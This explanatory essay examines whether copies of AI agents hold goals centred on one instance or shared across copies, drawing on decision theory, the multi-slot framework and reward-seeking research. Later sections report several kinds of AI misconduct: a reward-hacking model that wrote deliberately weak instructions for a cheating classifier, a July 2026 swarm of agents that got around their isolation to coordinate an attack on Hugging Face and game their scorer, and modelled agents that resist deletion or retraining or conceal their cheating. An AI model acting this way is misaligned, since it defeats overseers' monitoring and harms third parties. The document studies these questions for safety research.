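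The conflict disappears if the driver can randomise and chooses his credences in the right way. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which has an expected value of 4/3. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so a thirder gives them credences of 3/5 and 2/5. Leaving now has an expected value of (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is also (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6, and he has no reason to depart from the plan.

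Two pairings of credences and decision theory work this way. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies causal decision theory with a generalised form of thirding, and evidential decision theory with a generalised form of double halving. The ticket price of 4/5 came from combining thirding with evidential reasoning instead.

But a policy that an agent wouldn't want to depart from at any point isn't always a good one. Tewolde and colleagues call such a policy an *equilibrium* of the agent's decision theory. In single-player games, every policy that is best when judged from the start is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

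In Conitzer's Three Awakenings, always pressing Right pays Beauty $100. This policy is a causal equilibrium but not an evidential one, because an evidential reasoner compares it with always pressing Left, which pays $200. The best policy is to press Right with a probability of about 15% each time, which earns about $221 on average. If Beauty follows it, her expected payout is the same whichever button she presses now, so a causal reasoner has no reason to change it. Causal reasoning therefore allows her to follow the best policy but doesn't lead her to it, since she has no causal reason to stop always pressing Right either.

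Evidential reasoning can also lead to a poor outcome when the copies have different inputs. Suppose one instance has a blue prompt and another has a red one, and both want the same payoff. They get 100 if both go right, 1 if both go left, and 0 if they differ. The blue-prompt instance may treat its own act as evidence about other blue-prompt instances but not about the red one. If each expects the other to go left, both go left and get 1 instead of 100. A designer who can choose the policy for both prompts in advance can avoid this by having both go right.

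Tewolde and colleagues recommend judging an AI agent's choices by their effect on expected utility as calculated before the game begins. They contrast this with a "de se" perspective, in which an agent calculates what it can gain from its current situation onwards. If an instance reaches a situation once in a thousand runs, and acting differently there would gain it 1, the gain is 1 from the de se perspective and 0.001 from before the start. The same act is best from both perspectives. The perspectives differ when the plan never leads to the situation. The act then makes no difference to the expected utility calculated at the start, and an instance using the de se perspective would need beliefs about a situation it was certain not to be in.

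In all these games the player has a single payoff for each way the game can end, which is an uncentred goal, so "de se" here does not mean selfish. The results don't carry over to a centred goal such as "that I get it". When two copies compete for one credit, taking it with probability 1/2 gives them the highest equal chance of getting it, but a selfish causal reasoner still wants to take it with certainty. No choice of credences about being A or B changes this, since taking the credit is better for the instance whichever one it is.

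### Copies that are only similar

Instances that share weights usually have different contexts, so their choices may be related without being the same. Armstrong deals with such cases using *self-confirming linkings*. A linking restricts which combinations of choices two agents could make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both agents believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, and so they do choose alike. If they instead believe they will choose differently, both defect, so that linking is not self-confirming.

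For example, suppose each of two instances has an independent 50% chance of valuing a £1 ticket at five pence more than its face value. Both are otherwise selfless and are offered the same price. They can safely assume that they will decide alike if the price is below two-thirds of a pound or more than five pence above that. Between those prices, the assumption could fail if they relied on it. Armstrong doesn't claim that this theory is ideal for agents who differ. The theory also needs an agreed way to divide the gains when the agents would prefer different linkings.

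Agents that cooperate because they expect to choose alike can be exploited by agents whose choices aren't linked to theirs. Dai describes a population made up mostly of such cooperators, with a few undetected causal decision theorists among them. When agents meet at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the causal agents do better because they defect against partners who cooperate. One commenter on his post thinks this is no special problem for linked choice, since an agent always benefits when others believe their choices are tied to its own and it knows they aren't. For a group of copies, this means that a process's unverified claim to run the same model is a poor reason to cooperate with it.

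Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, try to replace the link with a belief about where the agent is. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. A causal decision theorist normally takes both, since the contents are already fixed. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might be the simulation. If the agent's credence in being the simulation is 1/2, the expected value of taking only the closed box is $499,500 higher than that of taking both, because its choice may cause the predictor to fill the box.

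This requires the simulated agent to want the real agent to get the money. A simulation with the goal "that I get rich" would gain nothing from the million dollars and would have no reason to prefer one box to two. Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent a utility function over final outcomes, again of the type U(w).

Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to agents who are only roughly alike. They use a function F to describe how another agent's behaviour depends on mine. If I cooperate with probability p, the other agent cooperates with probability F(p). In one example, a prisoner's twin decides twice, each time as though she ran three simulations of the prisoner and usually followed the majority. That makes six simulated choosers and one real one, so the prisoner gives a credence of 1/7 to being the real one. They prove that whenever F is differentiable (roughly, a smooth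 curve), there are self-locating beliefs for which causal decision theory permits the policy that is best from the start.

This can fail if F has a jump. For some such cases, Cooper and colleagues show that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes causal decision theory always compatible with the best policy. F has a jump, for example, when a partner cooperates only with instances that are at least 90% likely to cooperate themselves. An instance at 90% would lose its partner's help completely if it became slightly less cooperative, and no fixed number of imagined simulations reproduces a drop that sudden.

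## How self-relative goals enter formal models and training

Designers usually give a learning system its goal through a *reward*, a number the system receives as it acts, and a training procedure that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, rather than by stating the goal in a sentence. Such a goal can be centred even if nobody has written "I" or "my", because someone still has to decide whose reward counts for which instance.

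### Reward arrives at one instance

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent outputs an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent reads a reward off the observation. The cycle then repeats. A standard agent tries to maximise the sum of its own future rewards, discounting each one by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step it has to wait. If o(i, t) is the observation that instance i receives at step t, the goal is

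u(w, i) = Σ γᵗ × r(o(i, t)), summed over the steps t.

Two instances in the same world usually receive different observations, so this goal fails the constancy test.

The best-known theoretical model of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as maximising its total future reward, and presents it more as a formal definition than as an algorithm. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats it as one of a wider family of agents whose utility functions assign a number to each *history*, the sequence of an agent's own actions and observations. AIXI takes that number from its rewards, so a credit that reaches B adds nothing to A's utility unless it changes A's input. Dai found that a selfish agent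 of this sort, whose utility depends on its perceptions, wasn't reflectively consistent.

Reward also sets a default value for not existing. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses as background work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), which showed that we can interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, meaning a state where the reward is zero forever. If all the available rewards are negative, zero is better, so the agent tries to die. The same thing happened to the instance that scored minus one for every minute it worked, when never running counted as 0.

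### The multi-slot framework

AIXI is a single agent, and its definition doesn't cover what happens if someone copies it. Laurent Orseau's *multi-slot framework* extends the model to agents that the environment can copy and delete. It appeared in Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider's conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014).

A *slot* is a place where an agent's program can run, such as a computer or a robot body. Each time step has three stages:

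1. The agent in each occupied slot outputs an action.
2. The environment decides which slots to copy into which, and makes all the copies at once.
3. The environment sends an observation to each occupied slot.

Each slot can receive a copy from only one slot. An agent stays in its slot only if the environment copies that slot into itself. A slot that receives no copy becomes empty, so deletion doesn't need a separate operation. The agents can't see their slot numbers, the copying, or one another's actions. To get formal results, Orseau also rules out interaction, so what happens to an agent depends only on its own history and on the slot numbers.

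An agent that knows how its environment works may still not know which slot it is in. Orseau sets its credence in being in slot i to the probability that slot i contains an agent with its history, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all slots. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin and, if it lands tails, copies the agent in slot 1 into slot 2 and shows both copies the same thing. Slot 1 is certain to contain an agent with this history, and slot 2 has a 1/2 chance, so the agent's credence is 2/3 for slot 1 and 1/3 for slot 2. Its credence in tails is half of the first plus all of the second, or 2/3, so the formula builds in the thirder's answer.

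The agent's value function must also specify whose future rewards count. Orseau finds no single obvious way to carry over AIXI's definition. An agent could count the rewards of its first copy only, of every agent with the same history, or even of every agent that has at some point output the actions 11011. He works out three versions:

| Agent | Rewards that count | Type of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Static slot-centred | those that arrive in one predefined slot | U(w), a named goal |
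| Dynamic slot-centred | those that arrive in the slot the agent now occupies | u(w, i), with the hardware as "I" |
| Copy-centred | those of all the agent's copies, with weights | u(w, i), with the agent's successors as "I" |

Orseau compares the static version to caring about one bank account. All copies care about the same slot, as we would expect with a named goal. But agents can't interact, so a copy that knows it is in another slot can do nothing for the slot it cares about, and its formula gives every action a value of zero.

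In the dynamic version, the agent has to allow for not knowing later which slot it is in. Suppose it knows that it is in slot 3, and the environment is about to copy it into slots 3 and 4 and show both copies the same thing. It wants what is best for slot 3, but its successor there won't know which of the two slots it is in and will try to do well in both. The agent has to plan around a successor whose aims differ slightly from its own.

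The copy-centred version needs weights because an unweighted total may be infinite. If every agent doubles at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the discounted number of copies grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. Orseau divides the weight equally among an agent's immediate copies. He calls this choice arbitrary, but it usefully prevents a branch from increasing its share by copying itself, as it could if the agent averaged over all the copies that existed. For example, if A splits into A1 and A2, and A2 then splits again, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, provided A1 and A2 can tell themselves apart.

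### An agent's choice to be moved or copied

A companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, describes environments in which these agents can transfer or copy themselves to another machine. Orseau (2014) gives the results in *The Multi-Slot Framework*, the slides for his conference talk. In one environment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of S or have its program moved to another slot for a reward of G. In the other, if the agent chooses to go, the environment first copies it to the new slot. The copy gets G, while the original gets nothing and the environment then deletes it.

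| Agent | Goes, if the environment moves it | Goes, if the environment copies it and deletes the original |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | if G > S | if G > S(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Slot-centred | never | never |
| AIXI | if G > S | if G > S |

The slot-centred agent refuses because its own slot will be empty afterwards. The copy-centred agent is willing to move, but it requires a far larger reward if the original exists for a moment longer. Staying for ever is worth S/(1 − γ). If the agent always goes, half of its weight falls on an original that gets nothing, and half on a copy that gets G and then faces the same choice again. The value V of always going therefore satisfies V = ½(G + γV), which gives V = G/(2 − γ). With γ = 0.9, going is better than staying only if G is more than eleven times S.

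Both procedures end with one agent in the new slot and none in the old one. The factor of eleven comes entirely from counting a process that will be deleted as half of the agent's future. An operator who thinks it harmless to move software by copying it and then deleting the original could meet strong resistance from a copy-centred agent.

AIXI ignores the deletion because it has no concept of slots or copies and learns only from its own history. Every instance still learning belongs to the surviving line, so its records show that going yields G. Orseau wonders whether this is an "anthropic bias". It is one if the original's fate matters to the agent, because no amount of such experience could reveal the deletions.

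Orseau also considers a slot-centred learner that knows it will face copying and deletion but not which slot the survivor will occupy. If someone forces it to go or to stay for long enough, it will keep making the same choice when it is free to choose. He calls this identity by habituation. Two such learners could start with the same code and later make different choices about whether to be copied, just because their operators had treated them differently.

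### One network for several agents

Each agent in these models acts alone, but developers also train agents that affect one another. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, suggest finding an agent's "locus of self" from the information used to calculate its reward. If all of that information is private to one process, the agent is self-interested. If all the clones calculate identical rewards from shared information, the locus is the whole group. They argue that if someone accidentally clones a self-interested agent, neither clone can perfectly control the other, because both want the same scarce resource. Their proof is only a sketch, and it adds little to the example of A and B competing for one credit. They also note a risk for clones with a common goal, which have to recognise one another and might accept an intruder.

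A goal can be centred even if it depends on very little private information. Suppose all instances can read a scoreboard that lists everyone's credits. The scoreboard is all an instance needs to work out its reward if the reward is the total, but if the reward is "the entry in my row", the instance also needs its row number.

Developers who train several agents with one network often give the network each agent's number, an *agent index*, as an extra input. If every agent gets the same team reward R, the goal is U(w) = R(w), and the index only helps the agents divide the work, for example by the rule "take the credit if your number is 1". If agent i gets its own reward Rᵢ, the goal is u(w, i) = Rᵢ(w), and the index also determines which outcomes are good for that agent.

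Sharing weights doesn't by itself make agents cooperate, even if they always change together in training. Take the game in which A and B can each keep one credit or send two to the other, and let one network play for both. Write p(A) and p(B) for their probabilities of sending. A's expected reward is

1 − p(A) + 2p(B).

A common training method uses each agent's reward as feedback on that agent's own actions. Raising only p(A), the probability that A sends, lowers A's reward, and the same is true for B, so the network learns to keep and each agent ends up with one credit. But the two probabilities are always equal because they come from the same weights. If the method accounts for this, each agent's expected reward is 1 + p, where p is the shared probability of sending, and the network learns to send. Team reward also teaches it to send, because each decision to send adds one credit to the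 total. The two ways of using individual reward resemble causal and evidential reasoning about a linked choice, except that the developer chooses between them when she writes the training code.

In *self-play*, one network plays both sides of a game against itself. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) lists backgammon, Go, chess and shogi among the games in which self-play has produced superhuman players. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the last three, uses a network to estimate the result for the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a world w where White wins, u(w, White) = 1 and u(w, Black) = −1. The two values always add up to zero, so the sides' goals are directly opposed, as A's and B's were over the credit.

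The designer wants a centred goal here. If the network had the named goal "that White win", it would choose Black's moves to help White, and White would never learn to beat a serious opponent. With the centred goal, each side's improvement makes the game harder for the other, so the network always has an opponent of about its own strength.

Language models with the same weights can also have opposed rewards. In a debate protocol, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* observes that people often call the two debaters and the judge three different AIs because training gives them different incentives, although a developer may have fine-tuned all three from the same weights. In that case, the part of the prompt that assigns a role works much like an agent index. The rewards determine what training reinforces, but the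 resulting model may or may not seek reward, within its episode or beyond it.

### Rewards weighted by relatedness

Individual and team reward are the ends of a scale. Rosseau and colleagues fill in the middle with an idea from biology, *inclusive fitness*, on which natural selection can favour organisms that help their genetic relatives. They give each agent a "genotype", a short sequence of numbers, and measure the relatedness h(i, j) of two agents by the share of positions at which their sequences match. Agent i's reward is then

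r*(i) = Σ h(i, j) × r(j), summed over all agents j, including i itself.

If h(i, j) is 0 for everyone else, each agent's goal is its own reward. If it is 1 for everyone, all agents have the same goal, the total reward.

In one of their examples, the genotypes 1111 and 1110 match in three places out of four, so h = 3/4. Suppose A and B have these genotypes and only one of them can get a credit. For A, the credit is worth 1 if A gets it and 0.75 if B does, and for B the values are reversed. The goal is still centred, and each would still rather have the credit itself. But if B must either give the credit to A or let it expire, B now has a good reason to give it to A.

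The formula also changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises its partner's by b. Cooperation then changes the agent's weighted reward by hb − c, which is positive if c/b < h. This is the same condition as *Hamilton's rule*, which biologists use to predict when helpful behaviour will persist.

Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 agents, one for each possible genotype with two variants at each of six places. Each agent learned by trial and error how to treat each opponent. Agents could recognise their opponents but not see their genotypes. They learned to cooperate with those whose relatedness was above the threshold in Hamilton's rule and to defect against the rest. With individual rewards, they all defected.

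In a second experiment, agents couldn't recognise anyone and had to treat all their neighbours alike. They lived in eight communities of eight, each with its own genotype. Some cooperation appeared even with individual reward, but the weighted reward produced more. Cooperation also increased as links between communities became rarer.

The threshold in the first experiment follows algebraically from the reward formula, so the result mainly shows that independent learners can find it without being told who their relatives are. More interestingly, the scheme doesn't sort agents into teams. Suppose c/b is 1/2 and three agents have the genotypes 111111, 111100 and 001111. The first agent matches each of the others in four places out of six and cooperates with both, but those two match each other in only two places and defect against each other. Widening "I" to cover a group couldn't produce this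 pattern, because the first agent would have to belong to two opposed groups.

The scheme needs some adjustment for copies of one model. If we treat the weights as the genotype, all copies have a relatedness of 1 and the goal becomes the total across all copies, which creates the usual incentive to start more of them. A designer who wanted each copy to care only partly about the others would have to base relatedness on something that differs between copies, such as their tasks or users.

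### Agents that expect others to be like them

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, get copies to cooperate without changing their goals. AIXI predicts what it will observe, but it treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it is predicting. Their agents also predict their own actions, using hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent. An agent's action is then evidence about what similar agents will do, such as others built from the same base model.

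The designer doesn't have to tell the agents that they are alike. Like AIXI, the agents give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe's description is shorter when its two agents are similar, because much of one agent's program can be reused for the other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, such an agent reasons evidentially and cooperates for the sake of its own "personal reward".

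The goal is therefore as centred as before, and only the agent's beliefs have changed. Relatedness-weighted reward changes the goal instead of the beliefs. The two methods give different results when only one instance has a choice, for example if B can give A a credit that would otherwise expire. With the weighted reward, B gives A the credit because A's gain counts towards B's reward. If B relies on similarity, A has no choice for B's choice to be evidence about, so B has no reason to give unless it expects to need the same favour from a similar agent.

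Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth. The agents then settle into an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are to it. But an agent that correctly predicts what will happen can still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Two copies that had settled into defecting would see only defections, and might never learn that they could have cooperated.

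### "I want coffee"

So far the designer has supplied the reward, but a system can also learn its goals from people, whose goals often involve "I" and "my". In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a household robot watches Ana make herself coffee every morning and infers a function u(w, i) that is 1 if i has coffee. If the robot adopts this goal with itself as i, it will try to get coffee for itself. To get coffee for Ana, which is presumably what she wants from it, the robot has to keep her as i.

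*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* adopts the second reading and models the situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and a parameter θ that describes the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. Ana's coffee is therefore worth as much to the robot as to her, and the robot has a reason to watch her or ask her questions to learn more about θ. The robot's goal is the uncentred U(w) = u(w, Ana).

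This settles who "I" refers to in one household, but a manufacturer that sells a million robots can't give them all a goal that names Ana. Each robot needs the goal "that my owner has coffee", or u(w, owner(i)), which is centred again. If two robots with different owners are sent for the last bag of beans in the shop, they are in the same position as A and B with one credit, even though neither robot's goal is to benefit itself.

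In the post *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, Phil Goetz worries that people's values contain terms that refer to the people who have them, and that these terms may change their reference when an AI copies the values. For example, an AI that notices that people care most about the suffering of other people might conclude that humans matter, that anything with certain qualities matters, or that one's own kind matters. Goetz thinks evolution makes the last the most plausible account of human values, and an AI that adopted it would care about AIs. He writes that if AI learned human values, it would treat humans as humans treat cattle.

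An AI can't tell from observed behaviour alone whether the goal is "humans matter" or "my own kind matters". Everyone it observes is human, so both goals give the same value at every centre it has seen. They differ only when the centre is not human, as when it is the AI itself.

A commenter on the post replied that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem. An AI that watches a particular human try to get a cookie will learn that this human wants to have it, and won't start wanting the cookie for itself unless someone makes a special effort to cause that. The commenter conceded that there might be a problem for vaguer proposals, in which an AI learns human values "and then want[s] that".

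Goetz answered that this works only in toy examples. A real person's desire for a cookie depends on how hungry she is, how healthy the cookie is and what else she wants, so the robot has to know why she wants it. He also doubted that a coherent agent could understand human values well enough to serve them while keeping them separate from its own.

Goetz is right that the robot needs the reasons, and that many of them are about the person herself. But it can follow them by putting Ana in the place of "I", using u(w, Ana) rather than u(w, robot). This also deals with the example about suffering, because if Ana cares about her own kind, that means humans. If serving Ana's values is the robot's only final goal, it has no values of its own to keep apart from hers.

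The worry is stronger for systems that learn by imitation, because an imitator puts itself in the place of the person it copies. *Universal AI as Imitation* makes this explicit by defining the agent's target as the action that the world would have produced in the agent's place, and proves that the agent departs far from this target only finitely many times. If the examples show people making coffee for themselves, an imitator may learn to make coffee for itself. If they show waiters, it will learn to bring coffee to whoever orders it. A developer who relies on imitation can therefore choose what the system learns to do with "I want coffee" by choosing whether it imitates customers or waiters.

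## Whether trained models' goals are tied to one instance

A model that earned high rewards in training for writing code might have the goal of making the code work or the goal of getting reward. A goal of getting reward could cover only the model's current task, or it could cover every instance of the model. AI safety researchers debated in 2026 which of these is more likely.

### Reward for this episode or for all of them

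An *episode* is one training run-through of a task, whose score reinforces the actions taken in it. Let r(w, e) be the reward for episode e in world w. An *on-episode* reward-seeker wants only the reward that will reinforce what it is doing now, so its goal is u(w, e) = r(w, e), a centred goal with the episode at the centre. A *beyond-episode* reward-seeker wants reward for some larger self. If that self is everything that runs on its weights, its goal is

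U(w) = Σ r(w, e), summed over all episodes of those weights,

which has the same value for every copy.

Suppose A and B are writing different parts of one program, and the developer scores each on its own part. B can finish its part and earn a reward of 1, or abandon it and fix a fault in A's part, which earns A an extra 2. An on-episode reward-seeker would finish its own part, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker would help A. If they were working on unrelated programs, B could not help A, and its behaviour would not reveal which goal it had.

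What a model learns before any training on rewards is one reason to expect the wider goal. People write "Claude refused" or "ChatGPT got it wrong" as if each name referred to one agent, and models learn from that text. Developers then train a consistent character into the model. Anthropic, for instance, uses its constitution for Claude to try to give it a stable identity based on constraints that all its instances share. If most of this learning comes before training on rewards, "I" may already mean the weights, or every model called Claude, by the time the model begins to aim at reward.

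Training on rewards can instead favor goals tied to a single episode when episodes affect one another. If B helps A, training reinforces B's actions according to B's own score, which is 0, so the network becomes less likely to help next time. Another example is training a model to confess, where the model finishes a task and then has to report honestly, in a separate episode with its own reward, whether it cheated. An honest report may lead the developers to fix the flaw the model exploited, which would reduce the reward in later episodes. A beyond-episode reward-seeker therefore has a reason to hide its cheating, but doing so loses it reward in the confession episode.

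Much current training gives each instance its own problem and checks the answer, so episodes hardly interact. Both goals then lead to the same actions, so training can't favour either. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, makes a similar point about incentives from outside training, such as a promise of reward from someone who might control the model later. It argues that there probably isn't any selection pressure against reward-seekers caring about these distant incentives as well as the local ones that shaped them.

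Where episodes interact, training might narrow a beyond-episode goal to the current episode, or it might leave the goal in place and teach the model not to act on it during training, which researchers call *goal-guarding*. Narrowing looks like the smaller change, since both goals aim at reward and differ only in which episodes' reward counts. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also has more chances to act on its goal during training than a model whose goal is to make paperclips. Training tasks offer no way to make paperclips, so the paperclip model loses nothing by waiting, but they often offer ways to raise another episode's reward. Each time the reward-seeker does this by lowering its own reward, training weakens the goal.

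Other considerations favour a goal that extends across episodes. A slight shift towards caring about other episodes changes almost nothing the model does within a single episode, so even a model that seeks reward only in the current episode has little reason to resist the shift. A model that thinks about its goals may also come to find the boundary between episodes arbitrary.

The researchers who set out these arguments gave tentative odds for reward-seekers in near-future deployments:

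- 55% that they are on-episode;
- 25% that they are beyond-episode and guard their goal;
- 20% that they are beyond-episode and don't guard it.

These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't estimate how likely a model is to seek reward in the first place. The researchers favoured the first option because they doubted that near-future models would be good at goal-guarding, expected some interaction between episodes, and thought a model's idea of itself was easy to change. They also noted that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about the end of a conversation, as though it were the instance. The third reason seems to me the weakest support for a narrow goal, because if training can easily narrow what a model means by "I", a prompt or a saved note can also widen it.

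### Sub-agents and long tasks

Alex Meinke, a safety researcher, objects to two arguments of this kind for what he calls indexicality, meaning a goal tied to the present run. He thinks the text a model learns from before reward training could just as well favour goals about something "in the real world" over goals about one run. He finds it plausible that training several agents against one another makes goals narrower, but he thinks training on long tasks should make them wider. An agent with a long task may delegate parts of it to copies of itself, or have to continue from a summary when its context fills up. In both cases it does better if it treats the other instances' work as its own. Meinke expects that developers currently do substantially more of this training than of training agents against one another.

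Whether such training produces a beyond-episode goal depends on what counts as an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, and this set need not match a single transcript. If a lead agent and its five sub-agents all receive the score for the finished report, their six transcripts form one episode. A sub-agent that helps the others therefore raises its own episode's reward, so an on-episode reward-seeker would help too. This makes Meinke's argument good evidence against a goal tied to one instance, but weaker evidence for a goal that extends beyond the episode.

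The model could still learn a broader rule than the rewards required. "Help other instances of me" and "help the instances that share my reward" lead to the same actions throughout such training, but they lead to different actions when the model meets a copy that is working on a different task for someone else.

### Which instances are allies

Alex Mallen's Redwood essay treats reward-seekers as one kind of *fitness-seeker*, a model that wants to do well by whatever standard is used to select it, or wants something closely connected with doing well. A fitness-seeker might want reward on the episode. It might instead want the developer to deploy its present way of thinking, even if that meant getting less reward. Or it might care only about the *return* on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow.

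Mallen distinguishes these motives by an action's *terminal allies*, the actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing as the current action. If the goal is reward on the episode, an action's allies are all the actions that share its reward, while if the goal is return on the action, its only ally is itself.

Selfish actions don't always conflict. The return at step t is Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the reward at that step plus the discounted return at the next, so the current action does best if the next one maximises its own return. Mallen also observes that, under ordinary discounting, each step has no incentive to take control from the next. Conflict can come from details of the training method. For instance, some methods limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, which can give the actions in an episode slightly different incentives.

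The conflict is more direct between episodes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that one reward-seeking instance would "happily rat out" another if this earned it a reward. Suppose A has cheated, and B earns 1 for reporting it while A loses 3. B reports A if both have the centred goal, but stays silent if both want to maximise the total reward for their weights, because reporting would lower that total by 2.

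Whether a goal is tied to one instance matters most for projects too large for one episode. Mallen argues that an instance which cares only about a short episode is unlikely to try to take power from people, because it can't do so in the few actions it has within that episode. Many such instances would need a reason to work together. If they instead shared one uncentred goal, that goal would give them a reason, and each could start something that another would finish.

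Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring. Instances with separate goals could still cooperate if those that ended up in control of the rewards rewarded the ones that had helped them. In theory, they might not do so. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, whom a driver will take to town only if he will pay on arrival. A selfish hitchhiker gains nothing by paying once he is in town, so a driver who foresees this leaves him behind. But Mallen points out that an instance in full control of the rewards could reward its helpers while giving up very little, so even a slight regard for them would be enough.

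How far a goal is centred also depends on what the model counts as one episode. If it treats its entire deployment as one episode, all the actions in that deployment serve the same goal, and the goal is centred only in that it concerns this deployment rather than others.

A narrow goal may also widen during use. If one instance adopts a larger aim, perhaps because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, it can pass that aim on through shared memory or messages. Redwood Research counts this instability among the main risks from fitness-seekers, since the aim may need to arise only once. Mallen's example of a trait spreading this way is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. A model that tests as having a centred goal on its first day of deployment could therefore have a different goal a month later.

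### A classifier for somebody else's episode

One piece of evidence comes from a model that researchers deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. They asked it to write instructions for a classifier, a program to detect such cheating. The model's written reasoning was about weakening the classifier, and it wrote faulty instructions.

Nobody was going to apply the classifier to the episode in which the model wrote it. A weak classifier therefore couldn't protect the model's current reward, so a model that cared only about that reward had no reason to write one. Meinke considers the weak classifier mild evidence that the model valued reward at least partly non-indexically and wanted future instances of itself to get reward easily.

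The behaviour is evidence against a purely on-episode goal, but it doesn't show that the model was adding up its copies' rewards. The model had learned to cheat, so it might have worked against anything designed to stop cheating, whichever model the classifier was for. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model for two classifiers, one for its own successors and one for an unrelated company's model. If its goal included its copies' rewards, it should sabotage only the first. The model was also an artificial case, although its training used real production environments.

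### Cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

A much larger body of evidence comes from an attack in July 2026 by OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research.

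OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were instances of one internal research model, and most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own task and score.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They wanted a general method of getting a passing score, which would help every agent that had it. Even an agent that cared only about its own score had good reason to join the search, so most of the cooperation is consistent with either a centred or an uncentred goal.

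The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
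| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The two most common motives served the agent's own task, and helping others was the least common. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

Some agents, however, risked their own scores. They ran experiments whose results would reach the other agents only after their own run had ended, or that would almost certainly make them fail their own task if the experiment went wrong. One agent reasoned that a step it was taking helped the others but not itself. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* quotes Mallen, who took no part in the investigation, as "surprised by the degree of altruism between these agents".

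Many of these agents had seen an answer obtained by a forbidden route and believed that the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next, so they thought they had little to lose. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra describes one that hesitated because it had most of its budget left, then agreed to an experiment, reasoning that its own utility might already be near zero.

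An agent needs little concern for others to volunteer when its sacrifice would help hundreds of them. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by five percentage points each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.01 expected passes to produce 10. If it counts another agent's pass as *h* times its own, it should volunteer whenever *h* is more than 0.001. Even with a 60% chance of passing, it should volunteer if *h* is more than 0.06. An agent with a purely centred goal (*h* = 0) would still have no reason to volunteer, but such a sacrifice can't distinguish an agent with a fully uncentred goal (*h* = 1) from one that is almost entirely selfish.

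One agent seems to have been closer to the selfish end. It agreed to run another experiment, then withdrew shortly before submitting its answer. It estimated that the result would matter in fewer than 5% of cases and that running the experiment might carry a risk of more than 20% to its own task. An agent that wanted the highest total should have multiplied the benefit by the number of others who could use the result, but this agent's reasoning doesn't include that step.

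Agents that didn't need help are more informative. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, one agent with a solvable task found the answer legitimately, then confirmed for the others that their shortcut gave the same answer. This had no obvious benefit for its own score. But helping probably took little effort, and Cotra thinks the vast majority of agents exchanging messages had impossible tasks.

The agent that started the main message board handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. It may have cared about another instance, or it may have had the uncentred goal "that this task be solved".

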